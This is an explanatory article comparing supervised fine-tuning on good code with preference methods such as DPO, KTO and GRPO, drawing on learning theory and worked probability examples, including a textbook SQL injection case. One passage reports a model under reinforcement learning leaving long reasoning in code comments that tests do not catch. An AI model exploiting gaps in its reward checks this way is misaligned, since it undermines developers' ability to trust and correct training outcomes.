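# Learning Code Preferences from Good Examples Alone or from Good and Bad Examples Together

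## How code models are trained on good examples and on comparisons

A code language model is a neural network that writes source code by predicting text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and public code, which gives it a broad command of programming languages. Then they train it further, or fine-tune it, on a smaller set of examples that shape what it writes on request. The most common fine-tuning data pairs an instruction with a program that carries it out correctly, so it contains thousands of programs to imitate but none labelled as bad.

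Researchers disagree about whether training on good examples alone is enough. In *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation*, Yin, Ni and Yang (2026) argue that it does little to teach a model to tell better code from worse, because the model never sees a negative example. Several newer training methods supply such examples. What these methods add depends on what a model learns from a single program, which is easiest to see in a small case.

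### One task, four programs

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that finds a person's record in a database by name. A model might write any of these:

```python
# Correct
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchone()

# Incorrect: searches the wrong column
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE city = ?", (name,)).fetchone()

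# Correct but slow: reads the table row by row
def find_user(db, name):
    for row in db.execute("SELECT * FROM users"):
        if row["name"] == name:
            return row

# Correct but open to SQL injection
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'").fetchone()
```

The slow program returns the right record, and on a table of ten rows nobody would notice the delay. On ten million rows, a database with an index on names runs the first query almost at once, while the loop may read the whole table. The last program also returns the right record for "Alice", but it pastes the name into the text of the query. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` as a name, every row satisfies the condition and the function returns somebody else's record. This is SQL injection, one of the best-known entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public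 catalogue of types of software vulnerability.

### How a model assigns a probability to a program

A language model works on tokens, which are short fragments of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given an instruction and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole program is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

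Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the program, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The correct program and the wrong-column program are identical up to the word `WHERE`, and they differ in quality only because the next token is `name` in the correct program and `city` in the wrong one. If the model gives `name` a probability of 0.6 and `city` a probability of 0.02, and assigns the remaining tokens the same probabilities in both programs, the correct program is 30 times as probable as the wrong one.

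These products shrink fast. A program of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, here about −10.5. Length strongly affects this total because each extra token can only lower it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) compared ways to pick one program out of many written by the Codex model. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat picking at random, while picking by the total could do slightly worse than random.

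Fine-tuning changes only $\theta$. Each update shifts the probabilities at every position of the training example, which also changes the probabilities of other programs. Because all the probabilities must still sum to one, raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others, though not necessarily the bad ones. The injectable program shares most of its tokens with the correct one, so an update that raises the probability of the correct program may well raise that of the injectable one too. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported this kind of side effect.

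### What counts as better code

Yin and colleagues define code preferences as human tendencies toward particular characteristics of code, such as correctness or efficiency. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, takes four such characteristics from an international standard for software quality: correctness, efficiency, security, and the broader category of readability and maintainability. Here, "style" means this last category, which covers naming, structure, complexity and documentation.

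Machines can check these qualities to different degrees. For correctness, a computer runs the program against tests, and the result is only as reliable as the tests. A test suite with a single user whose name and city happened to be the same would pass the wrong-column program. For efficiency, a computer can time two programs to find which is faster, but timing can't show that no faster program exists. Security tools look for known patterns of weakness or try actual attacks, so they can prove that a vulnerability exists but can rarely prove that there are none. Style is the least settled of the four. An analyser can count long functions or code smells, which are patterns in working code that suggest poor design or upkeep, but whether a colleague will find the code easy to read is largely for that colleague to judge.

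In practice, code can also do well on some of the four qualities and poorly on others. Kadam ran current models as agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, and found that they wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks. Only 70 of the 628 reviewed studies measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve, so when a study reports a gain in speed, for example, we usually don't know how security or readability changed.

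### Writing, ranking and judging

"Knowing good code from bad" can mean at least three things. A model may write good code when given a task. It may assign good programs a higher probability than bad ones. Or it may correctly tell a user which of two programs is better when asked. People easily confuse these abilities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The usual yardstick for writing is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all tests. Drawing exactly $k$ programs gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number $n$ per problem, counted the $c$ that passed, and computed

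$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of $k$ programs contains no passing one. Take ten programs of which three pass. Pass@1 is then 0.3. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to draw five programs from ten, and 21 of them miss all three passing programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tests know nothing of speed or attackers, and the slow and injectable lookups count as full successes.

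A model can get better at writing without getting any better at ranking. In the invented figures below, fine-tuning on correct programs has taught a model to stop producing answers that do not run or that solve some other problem. (Real probabilities for single programs are usually far smaller.)

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 10% | 22% |
| Wrong-column program | 5% | 11% |
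| Slow program | 5% | 11% |
| Injectable program | 20% | 44% |
| Everything else, all of it failing | 60% | 12% |

Training raises the model's pass@1 from 35% to 77%. But it multiplies the probability of each of the four programs by 2.2, so the ratios between them don't change, and the injectable program is still twice as probable as the safe one.

Codex shows the gap between generating a correct program and picking it out from other samples. Chen and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Further fine-tuning on only positive examples, in this case correctly implemented functions, raised the share of problems solved with one sample from 28.8% to 37.7%. When they drew 100 samples per problem from the fine-tuned model, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability gave a correct program for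 only 44.5%. The model's probabilities therefore carried some information about correctness, enough to close about a sixth of the difference in success rate between picking a sample at random and always picking a correct one when it existed.

When a user asks a model to compare two programs in the prompt, its verdict depends on the probability of a few words such as "the first one", not on the probability of either program. These verdicts can change for irrelevant reasons. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes models that correctly rejected a faulty program, then accepted it after edits that did not change its behaviour. Even adding meaningless code could change a verdict to "correct". Some developers now train judging as a separate skill. *SWE-Critix* (2026) presents a model built only to assess the work of coding agents. Its developers first fine-tuned it on a small set of worked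 judgements, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the final verdict.

### Training on good programs

Every training method minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right]$$

where $y^+$ is a program to imitate and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the training data. In the table above, the loss on the correct program falls from 2.30 to 1.51 as its probability rises from 10% to 22%. No bad program appears anywhere in the formula. The injectable lookup could double, halve or stay put, and the loss would register none of it except through what was left over for the correct one.

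### Training on pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of programs for the same instruction, one preferred ($y^+$) and one dispreferred ($y^-$). The paper gives coding as one motivation. A coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but favour the rarer high-quality code in its training data when it writes.

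The loss comes out of an older procedure in a few steps. Assume that each program has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of people preferring one program to another is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The older procedure estimates the reward from comparisons and then trains the model to earn as much of it as possible, less a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. One can write down the best solution to that problem exactly:

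$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and since it runs over every possible program nobody can compute it. But solving the equation for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the awkward last term is the same for both programs in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply:

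$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred program and lowers that of the dispreferred one, giving the most weight to the pairs that the model currently gets most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

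In the lookup example, suppose the reference model gives the correct program a probability of 10% and the injectable one 20%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 15% and 5%, the loss drops to 0.61. It also drops to 0.61 if the correct program falls to 5% and the injectable one to 1.67%, because in both cases the correct program becomes three times as probable as the injectable one. The DPO loss rewards ranking the correct program above the injectable one, but it doesn't ensure that the model writes the correct program more often.

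### Training on single labels, and on single tokens

Pairs are a nuisance to collect. Running the tests on a program yields a plain pass or fail, and on a hard problem every sample may fail and leave nothing to pair. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a label of good or bad on each program. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its shape from prospect theory, an account in psychology of how people value gains and losses against a reference point. The loss is

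$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

The term $r_\theta(x,y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the program's probability relative to the reference model. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. A good program lowers the loss only to the extent that its $r_\theta$ rises above $z_0$, and a bad one only to the extent that its $r_\theta$ falls below $z_0$. $\beta$ controls how quickly this effect levels off. Developers can adjust the weights for good and bad examples, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ ($\lambda_y$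 is whichever applies), when one kind is scarce. With one good program for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving the good ones ten to fifteen times the weight.

The KTO paper reports that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that on one 7-billion-parameter model it still beat DPO with up to 90% of the good examples removed. KTO's advantage was much smaller on code. After training on general chat feedback, one model solved 30.1% of HumanEval with SFT alone, 30.1% with DPO and 30.9% with KTO. On school mathematics, the figures were 39.0%, 40.0% and 53.5%. Chat feedback is poor training data for code, so the near-tie on HumanEval is only weak evidence against either method.

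Both DPO and KTO score whole programs. Unlikelihood training goes down to the token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, devised it for ordinary prose, where models trained only to imitate human writing kept repeating themselves: 43% of the short word sequences in their model's output were repeats, against 0.5% in the human text. At each position $t$ their loss adds a penalty to the usual imitation term:

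$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\right) - \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability, $\mathcal{C}^t$ is the set of tokens to discourage at position $t$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 1, an unwanted token with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 0.01, so the penalty becomes small once the token is unlikely. For code, this precision would let a developer penalise the `{name}` that makes the lookup injectable without penalising the many tokens the unsafe and safe versions share, provided that a person or tool has identified which tokens to penalise.

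### Training on the model's own attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, is a form of reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a test or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For each task the model produces a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer's score is its reward relative to the group:

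$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass their tests and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing program scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training raises the tokens of the first two and lowers those of the other six, with limits on how far one update may go and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The negative examples here are on-policy data, that is, mistakes the model itself has just made, whereas a DPO dataset may contain mistakes that it would never make. *DeepSeekMath* also sets these methods side by side by asking what multiplies the gradient of the log-probability in each. For SFT the multiplier is always 1. DPO and GRPO let it go negative.

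### How current models combine these methods

Few recent laboratory recipes rely on imitation alone. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model *Olmo 3* (2025) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It also compared further SFT on good answers alone with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse ones from a far weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model. More SFT on the better answers lowered the model's scores on every evaluation task, while DPO on the pairs produced strong gains in mathematics and code reasoning. The model had apparently learned what it could from imitating the better answers, but could still learn from comparing them with worse ones. However, this result comes from one general-purpose model, and the gains are in correctness, not efficiency, security or style.

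Many coding models go almost directly from SFT to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for coding and other fields, each with SFT and then GRPO, and then transferring their abilities into a single model. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) bases the training signal for software tasks on tests that failed before the repair and must pass after it, and on tests that already passed and must still pass. The group of attempts compared on each task can be large, and Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per training batch. A group is useful only if its results differ, because when all attempts pass or all fail, each gets a relative score of zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026) drops groups with uniform results and samples new ones.

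Comparisons can also influence the choice of positive examples. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team sampled several answers to each request, had a judging model compare them in pairs, and fine-tuned on data ranked by those comparisons. The loss may be plain SFT, but many negative judgments helped determine which answers the model learned to imitate. The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning with unit tests, including on tasks that asked for secure code or the repair of a vulnerability.

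Tests remain the main source of negative signals, which favours correctness over the other three preferences. Cursor, which makes a widely used code editor, describes rewards for coding style as well as correctness in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Because of these extra rewards, Cursor's researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would turn trivial differences in behaviour into large scores when every attempt in a group is equally correct. At one point the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, which tests do not catch, and the researchers added further rewards as such behaviours appeared.

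## What theory says can be learned from good examples alone

The SFT loss includes no bad programs, but a learner that sees enough acceptable programs might still work out what makes a program unacceptable. Theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s. They use the word "language" for any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. Here the language is the set of programs that meet some standard.

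### Identifying a standard from acceptable programs

In 1967 E. Mark Gold introduced a model called identification in the limit. A learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and presents its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string the learner names a candidate, and it succeeds if from some point on it always names the right one. It never sees a string from outside the language, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are correct.

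Suppose a company has one of two standards for database lookups. The lenient standard accepts any query that returns the right record, and the strict one also requires the query to be safe from SQL injection. Every query that meets the strict standard also meets the lenient one, so a learner that sees only safe queries can never rule out the lenient standard. It can still succeed by guessing "strict" and switching if an unsafe query turns up, but it can't know in advance how many examples it needs. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) makes this point with a similar pair of languages, all strings and all strings of even length, where the next string may have odd length no matter how many even-length strings the learner has seen.

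When the list of candidates is infinite, identification can fail. Suppose the company limits functions to some unknown number of lines, or has no limit. The adversary shows functions of up to ten lines until the learner guesses that the limit is ten. The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when the limit really is ten. The adversary then adds eleven-line functions until the learner guesses eleven, and so on. The full stream contains functions of every length, so the right answer is "no limit", but the learner never settles on it because it keeps guessing a finite limit.

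Gold proved that identification from positive examples is impossible even for quite simple families of languages. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success, which *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates. Each candidate language must have a finite "tell-tale" set of strings that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate inside it. The "no limit" standard has no such set, because any finite set of functions has a longest member, and a standard with its limit at that length would allow them all.

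Including bad examples and labeling them removes this difficulty. If the adversary presents every program and marks each one acceptable or unacceptable, a learner can identify the target in any countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the line-limit example, the learner guesses "no limit" until it sees a function rejected for its length. After that, it guesses a limit one line below the length of the shortest such function it has seen.

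Cognitive scientists have long used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with knowledge specific to language, because they rarely hear which sentences are wrong. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about exactly what the theorem shows.

### Writing acceptable programs without knowing the standard

A coding model only has to write programs that meet a standard, not name the standard. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task to match, requiring that from some point on, every string it outputs be a new member of the language. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages. The collection can be very broad, since all the standards that people could write down as finite texts form a countable list. However, the algorithm needs a way to check whether a given program meets a given candidate standard.

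In the line-limit example, the learner can take any function it has seen and rename a variable. The new function has the same number of lines, so it is acceptable whatever the limit is. The general algorithm also finds acceptable strings without identifying the true language. It drops the candidate languages that the examples contradict and arranges some of the rest in a chain, each contained in the one before. After a finite time, the true language is somewhere in this chain. The learner can't tell where, but any string from a language further down the chain also belongs to the true language, so it can choose strings from there.

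The drawback is a narrow range of outputs. The variable-renamer never produces a longer function, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may likewise draw on smaller and smaller parts of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner could avoid errors and still cover the whole language. For models that write one token at a time, they proved that positive examples don't suffice for this unless they also suffice for identification. With negative examples, it is possible for every countable collection of languages. A coding model can often do without this breadth, since most users want one working function, not every possible one.

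### Recognising unacceptable programs

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added a detector to Gold's setting. The detector sees examples from the true language and can check whether a language model can produce any given string. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces anything outside the true language. They proved that a detector can do this from positive examples exactly when a learner can identify the language from them.

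The line limits show why. A model that writes functions of every length is faulty if the company has any limit and sound if it has none. The adversary shows functions of up to ten lines until the detector calls the model faulty, then adds eleven-line functions until the detector calls it faulty again, and keeps raising the length this way. The finished stream contains every length, so the company has no limit and the model is sound, but the detector has called it faulty infinitely many times.

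With labelled negatives, a simple rule works for every countable collection. The detector classifies the model as sound until a program appears in the stream that is labelled "unacceptable" and that the model can produce. Every bad program eventually appears with its label, so the detector eventually flags any model that can write one and never flags a model that can't.

Together, these results show that a learner may be able to write acceptable programs forever and still be unable to certify that another program writer does so. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) applies this distinction to code models, arguing from theory that they steadily produce valid programs but cannot reliably decide whether an arbitrary program is valid. Zhao doesn't test this claim on models.

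The detection theorem also doesn't prove that a model trained on good code must fail when a user asks which of two programs is better. The theorem concerns everything a model can write, which may be an infinite set. For a single program, rejecting it until it appears among the examples succeeds in the limit, even without negatives, because every acceptable program eventually appears and no unacceptable one ever does. This rule satisfies the definition, but it would be useless for code review because it rejects all good code that hasn't already appeared.

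Negative examples usually reach a model in pairs, as in DPO, and the label on each member matters. Li and colleagues studied pairs in which one item is acceptable and the other is not, but nothing marks which is which. If one possible standard accepts $a_1, a_2, \dots$, another accepts $b_1, b_2, \dots$, and they have no program in common, a single positive example shows which standard is correct, but the pairs $\{a_1,b_1\}, \{a_2,b_2\}, \dots$ fit both equally well. On clean data, any collection of standards that a learner can identify from unmarked pairs can also be identified from positive examples, but the reverse is not always true.

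Errors in the data can reverse this. Suppose that every program is acceptable except one, and that the positive examples may include one mistake. A stream listing every program is then consistent with any program being the bad one, so the learner can't identify it. If the learner instead sees pairs of good and bad programs, every correct pair contains the bad program, and the learner can find it by choosing the program missing from the fewest pairs. This works for any finite number of corrupted pairs. Instruction datasets do contain faulty programs, so this robustness could matter in practice, though it depends on an unusually simple standard.

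### How far the analogy with code models holds

Kalavasis and colleagues found that the collections that are impossible to identify in Gold's model remain so when the examples are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. This result is relevant to code because its training data come from people and models that aren't trying to mislead the learner, whereas Gold's model allows an adversary to arrange the examples for that purpose.

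The original results also give no rates, so "eventually" could mean after more examples than anyone will ever collect. Kalavasis and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that, for generation without full breadth, the chance of error can fall exponentially with the number of examples. But the speed depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use their result to work out how many examples are needed.

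Real models never stop making mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a learner to keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate, which makes it possible to generate from some additional collections. All of these collections are uncountable, so they contain more standards than people could write down one by one.

The largest difference between Gold's learner and a code model is prior knowledge. Gold's learner starts with a list of candidates and no experience of any of them, whereas a code model has seen plenty of bugs and vulnerabilities before fine-tuning. A code model also learns by lowering a loss instead of running Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, so we also need to know what a low loss implies.

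### What a perfect fit to the training data implies

Yin and colleagues prove that SFT can reach a loss of zero only if the probability of the preferred program goes to 1 and that of every other program for the same instruction goes to 0. They also prove that DPO can reach a loss of zero only if the probability of the dispreferred program goes to 0, but the probability of the preferred program need not go to 1.

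The SFT half follows from the logarithm, since $-\log p$ is zero only when $p$ is 1. For the DPO half, it helps to write the loss for one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss can approach zero only if the fraction does. The reference probabilities are fixed, so the dispreferred program must become vanishingly improbable compared with the preferred one. (One line of the published proof swaps the two reference probabilities. The slip is harmless, because both are positive constants and the limit is the same either way.)

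Yin and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible answers and one training pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The third answer is not in the data.

| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (dispreferred) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero DPO loss (one solution of many) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the DPO solution, the preferred answer is less probable than it was before training. The loss is still zero, as it would be for (0.9, 0, 0.1) or (0.001, 0, 0.999).

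The training loss never quite reaches zero, and how close it comes depends heavily on $\beta$. If the dispreferred answer still has a probability of 0.001, so that the model's probabilities are (0.2, 0.001, 0.799), the fraction in the formula is 0.0075. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss is about 0.0075. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is 0.48, not far below the 0.69 at which training began, and reducing it to 0.01 would require a fraction of about $10^{-20}$. For a 200-token program, that is an average drop of only about 0.23 per token in log-probability relative to the preferred program. Still, a model can rank the pair correctly by a wide margin while its DPO loss remains far from the limit that the theorem describes.

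The theorem also does not determine which of the many zero-loss solutions training will find. A toy model can keep a separate adjustable score for each answer and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In this model, a DPO update raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves $y_3$ alone. If training starts from the reference model in the table, raising the score of $y_1$ by 1 and lowering that of $y_2$ by 1 gives (0.59, 0.05, 0.36), and further training takes $y_1$ towards 1. The toy model therefore moves away from Yin and colleagues' solution of (0.2, 0, 0.8). In a neural network, however, an update meant to push down $y_2$ can also push down $y_1$, and whether it does has to be measured.

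From the theorem and some early measurements, Yin and colleagues derive two hypotheses, which they test on six code preferences. They expect SFT to be enough when people can objectively verify the best solution, which they argue is true of correctness and security, and suggest that DPO may even do harm there. They expect SFT followed by DPO to do better when people can't verify the best solution, as with efficiency. SFT pulls the model towards the demonstrated program even if a faster one exists, while DPO leaves room for the model to assign probability to programs that nobody has demonstrated.

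The reasoning about efficiency has a gap, because the DPO loss can be zero when the model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.8, whether $y_3$ is a faster program, a slower one or one that deletes the database. If DPO does lead a model to faster programs, the model must have learned some general features of fast code from many pairs. The theorem does not account for such learning because it treats each instruction separately.

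A task usually has many correct programs, but the reasoning about correctness treats only one as the answer. If the data contain two correct programs for the same instruction, equally often, the lowest loss SFT can reach is 0.69, by giving each a probability of one half. If the data contain only one, zero loss means that all other correct programs have a probability of zero, just like the incorrect ones, so a perfectly fitted model has learned to separate the program it saw from everything else rather than good programs from bad ones.

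### New tasks with many correct answers

Developers care more about how a model responds to new instructions than to the ones it was trained on. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies SFT from this angle. In its setup, each training question comes with one correct answer out of possibly many, and the learner must give a correct answer, though not a particular one, to questions it has not seen. An unknown rule determines which answers are correct, and the learner knows a list of candidate rules.

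SFT chooses the model that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail with just two rules and two answers. In a database-lookup version of their example, the strict rule accepts only the safe query, and the lenient rule accepts both the safe and the injectable query. If the strict rule is the true one, all the demonstrations are safe and both rules fit them perfectly. A model that writes the safe query on every training question and the injectable query on every other question follows the lenient rule throughout, so it has maximum likelihood and the SFT loss does not exclude it.

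SFT won't necessarily produce such a model. A neural network that has learned to write safe queries in thousands of training tasks will probably also write them in similar new tasks. But that behaviour comes from how networks generalise, and low SFT loss alone doesn't guarantee it.

Joshi and colleagues also found a learner that does have a guarantee, and it uses positive examples only. It gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and works through the questions one at a time:

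1. It gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rules that accept it.
2. It then sees a demonstrated answer and discards every rule that rejects that answer.
3. Among the remaining rules, it doubles the weight of each one that rejects the answer it gave itself.

In the lookup example, both rules accept the safe query and only one accepts the injectable query, so the learner writes the safe query from the start without needing to find out which rule is true. In general, the learner makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With a million candidate rules, that is at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces, even though nobody tells it when an answer is wrong.

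The learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. It always picks the answer with the most weight behind it, so doubling never adds more weight than discarding removes, and the total never grows. But each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which can't exceed the total.

In this setting, the failure comes from maximum likelihood, and a better method learns from the same data. This counts against the broad claim that good examples can't teach a model to avoid bad answers. The better method would be hard to apply to code, though, because it has to track every candidate rule and find the answer with the most weighted support among them.

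Maximum likelihood has its own guarantee under stronger assumptions about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's habits match one of $N$ candidate models and all of their answers are correct, Joshi and colleagues bound the error rate of maximum likelihood by $6\log(2N/\delta)/m$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million candidates and $\delta$ at 5%, about 10,500 examples keep the error rate at or below 1%. So SFT can avoid bad programs by closely imitating a programmer who avoids them, but its model must be able to represent that programmer's choices, including those that don't affect quality.

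Positive examples can still be insufficient, whatever method is used to learn from them. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from demonstrations with learning from right-or-wrong verdicts on the learner's own guesses. One of its examples has three possible answers, which could stand for a library call and two hand-written routines. Under one kind of standard, the library call is always acceptable, and so is one of the two routines, which varies from task to task. Under the other kind, both routines are always acceptable and the library call never is.

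One verdict on the library call shows which kind of standard applies, and after that the learner can give the same answer to every task. But if the programmer who writes the demonstrations never uses the library call, the learner sees a mixture of the two routines. That mixture fits both kinds of standard, so no number of demonstrations lets the learner answer new tasks reliably. The acceptable routine can be chosen separately for each of infinitely many tasks, so the list of possible standards is infinite and Joshi and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply.

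Even where demonstrations suffice, a learner may need a great many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that when a task has up to $\ell$ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, while the number of verdicts grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. With three correct answers per task, cutting the error rate to a tenth of its value could take about a thousand times as many demonstrations but only about ten times as many verdicts. These are worst cases, and other standards of the same formal complexity require far fewer demonstrations.

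### What positive examples already reveal about bad code

Few real datasets of good programs are as free of information about bad ones as the theory assumes. Choosing which programs to include means comparing them with others, as the Qwen Team did when it ranked candidate answers before fine-tuning. Zhao similarly points out that when developers filter data with compilers and tests, the training data reflects the results.

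The effect is easy to calculate when developers sample programs from the model itself, keep some and fine-tune on those. Take the invented starting probabilities from the database example, and suppose that the fine-tuned model comes to match the kept programs exactly:

| Answer | Before | After keeping programs that pass the tests | After keeping programs that also pass a security check |
|---|---|---|---|
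| Correct program | 10% | 29% | 67% |
| Wrong-column program | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow program | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| Injectable program | 20% | 57% | 0% |
| Everything else, all of it failing | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Although the model never trains on a rejected program, the injectable program disappears with the security check and becomes almost three times as probable as before without it. For a given task, the first update points, on average, in the same direction as a reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for kept programs and 0 for rejected ones. So comparing "SFT" with "DPO" may mean comparing two ways of teaching the model the same judgements, especially when the preferred programs in the DPO pairs were selected by comparison with the dispreferred ones.

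When bad examples are filtered out of the data, a learner can infer what was rejected only from what is missing, which is weak evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose a programmer writes a certain vulnerability in 1% of programs. Even without filtering, a sample of 100 of their programs would have a 37% chance of not containing it, and it takes about 300 programs to bring that chance below 5%. A single program labelled as vulnerable is direct evidence that the learner should avoid that program, provided the label is right.

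## What happens to the probabilities of good and bad code during training

Theory leaves open how an update on a good program changes the probability of a bad one. Researchers pause training at regular intervals and record the log-probability that the model gives to a fixed set of answers, some of which it never trains on. Their results for SFT conflict, but their results for DPO are largely consistent. Oddly, DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the dispreferred one.

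### Whether SFT also raises bad programs

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset of chat replies that people had compared in pairs. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than their preferred counterparts. The researchers argue that this happens because supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the style of the dialogue, which both replies share, and the loss does not penalize the rejected reply.

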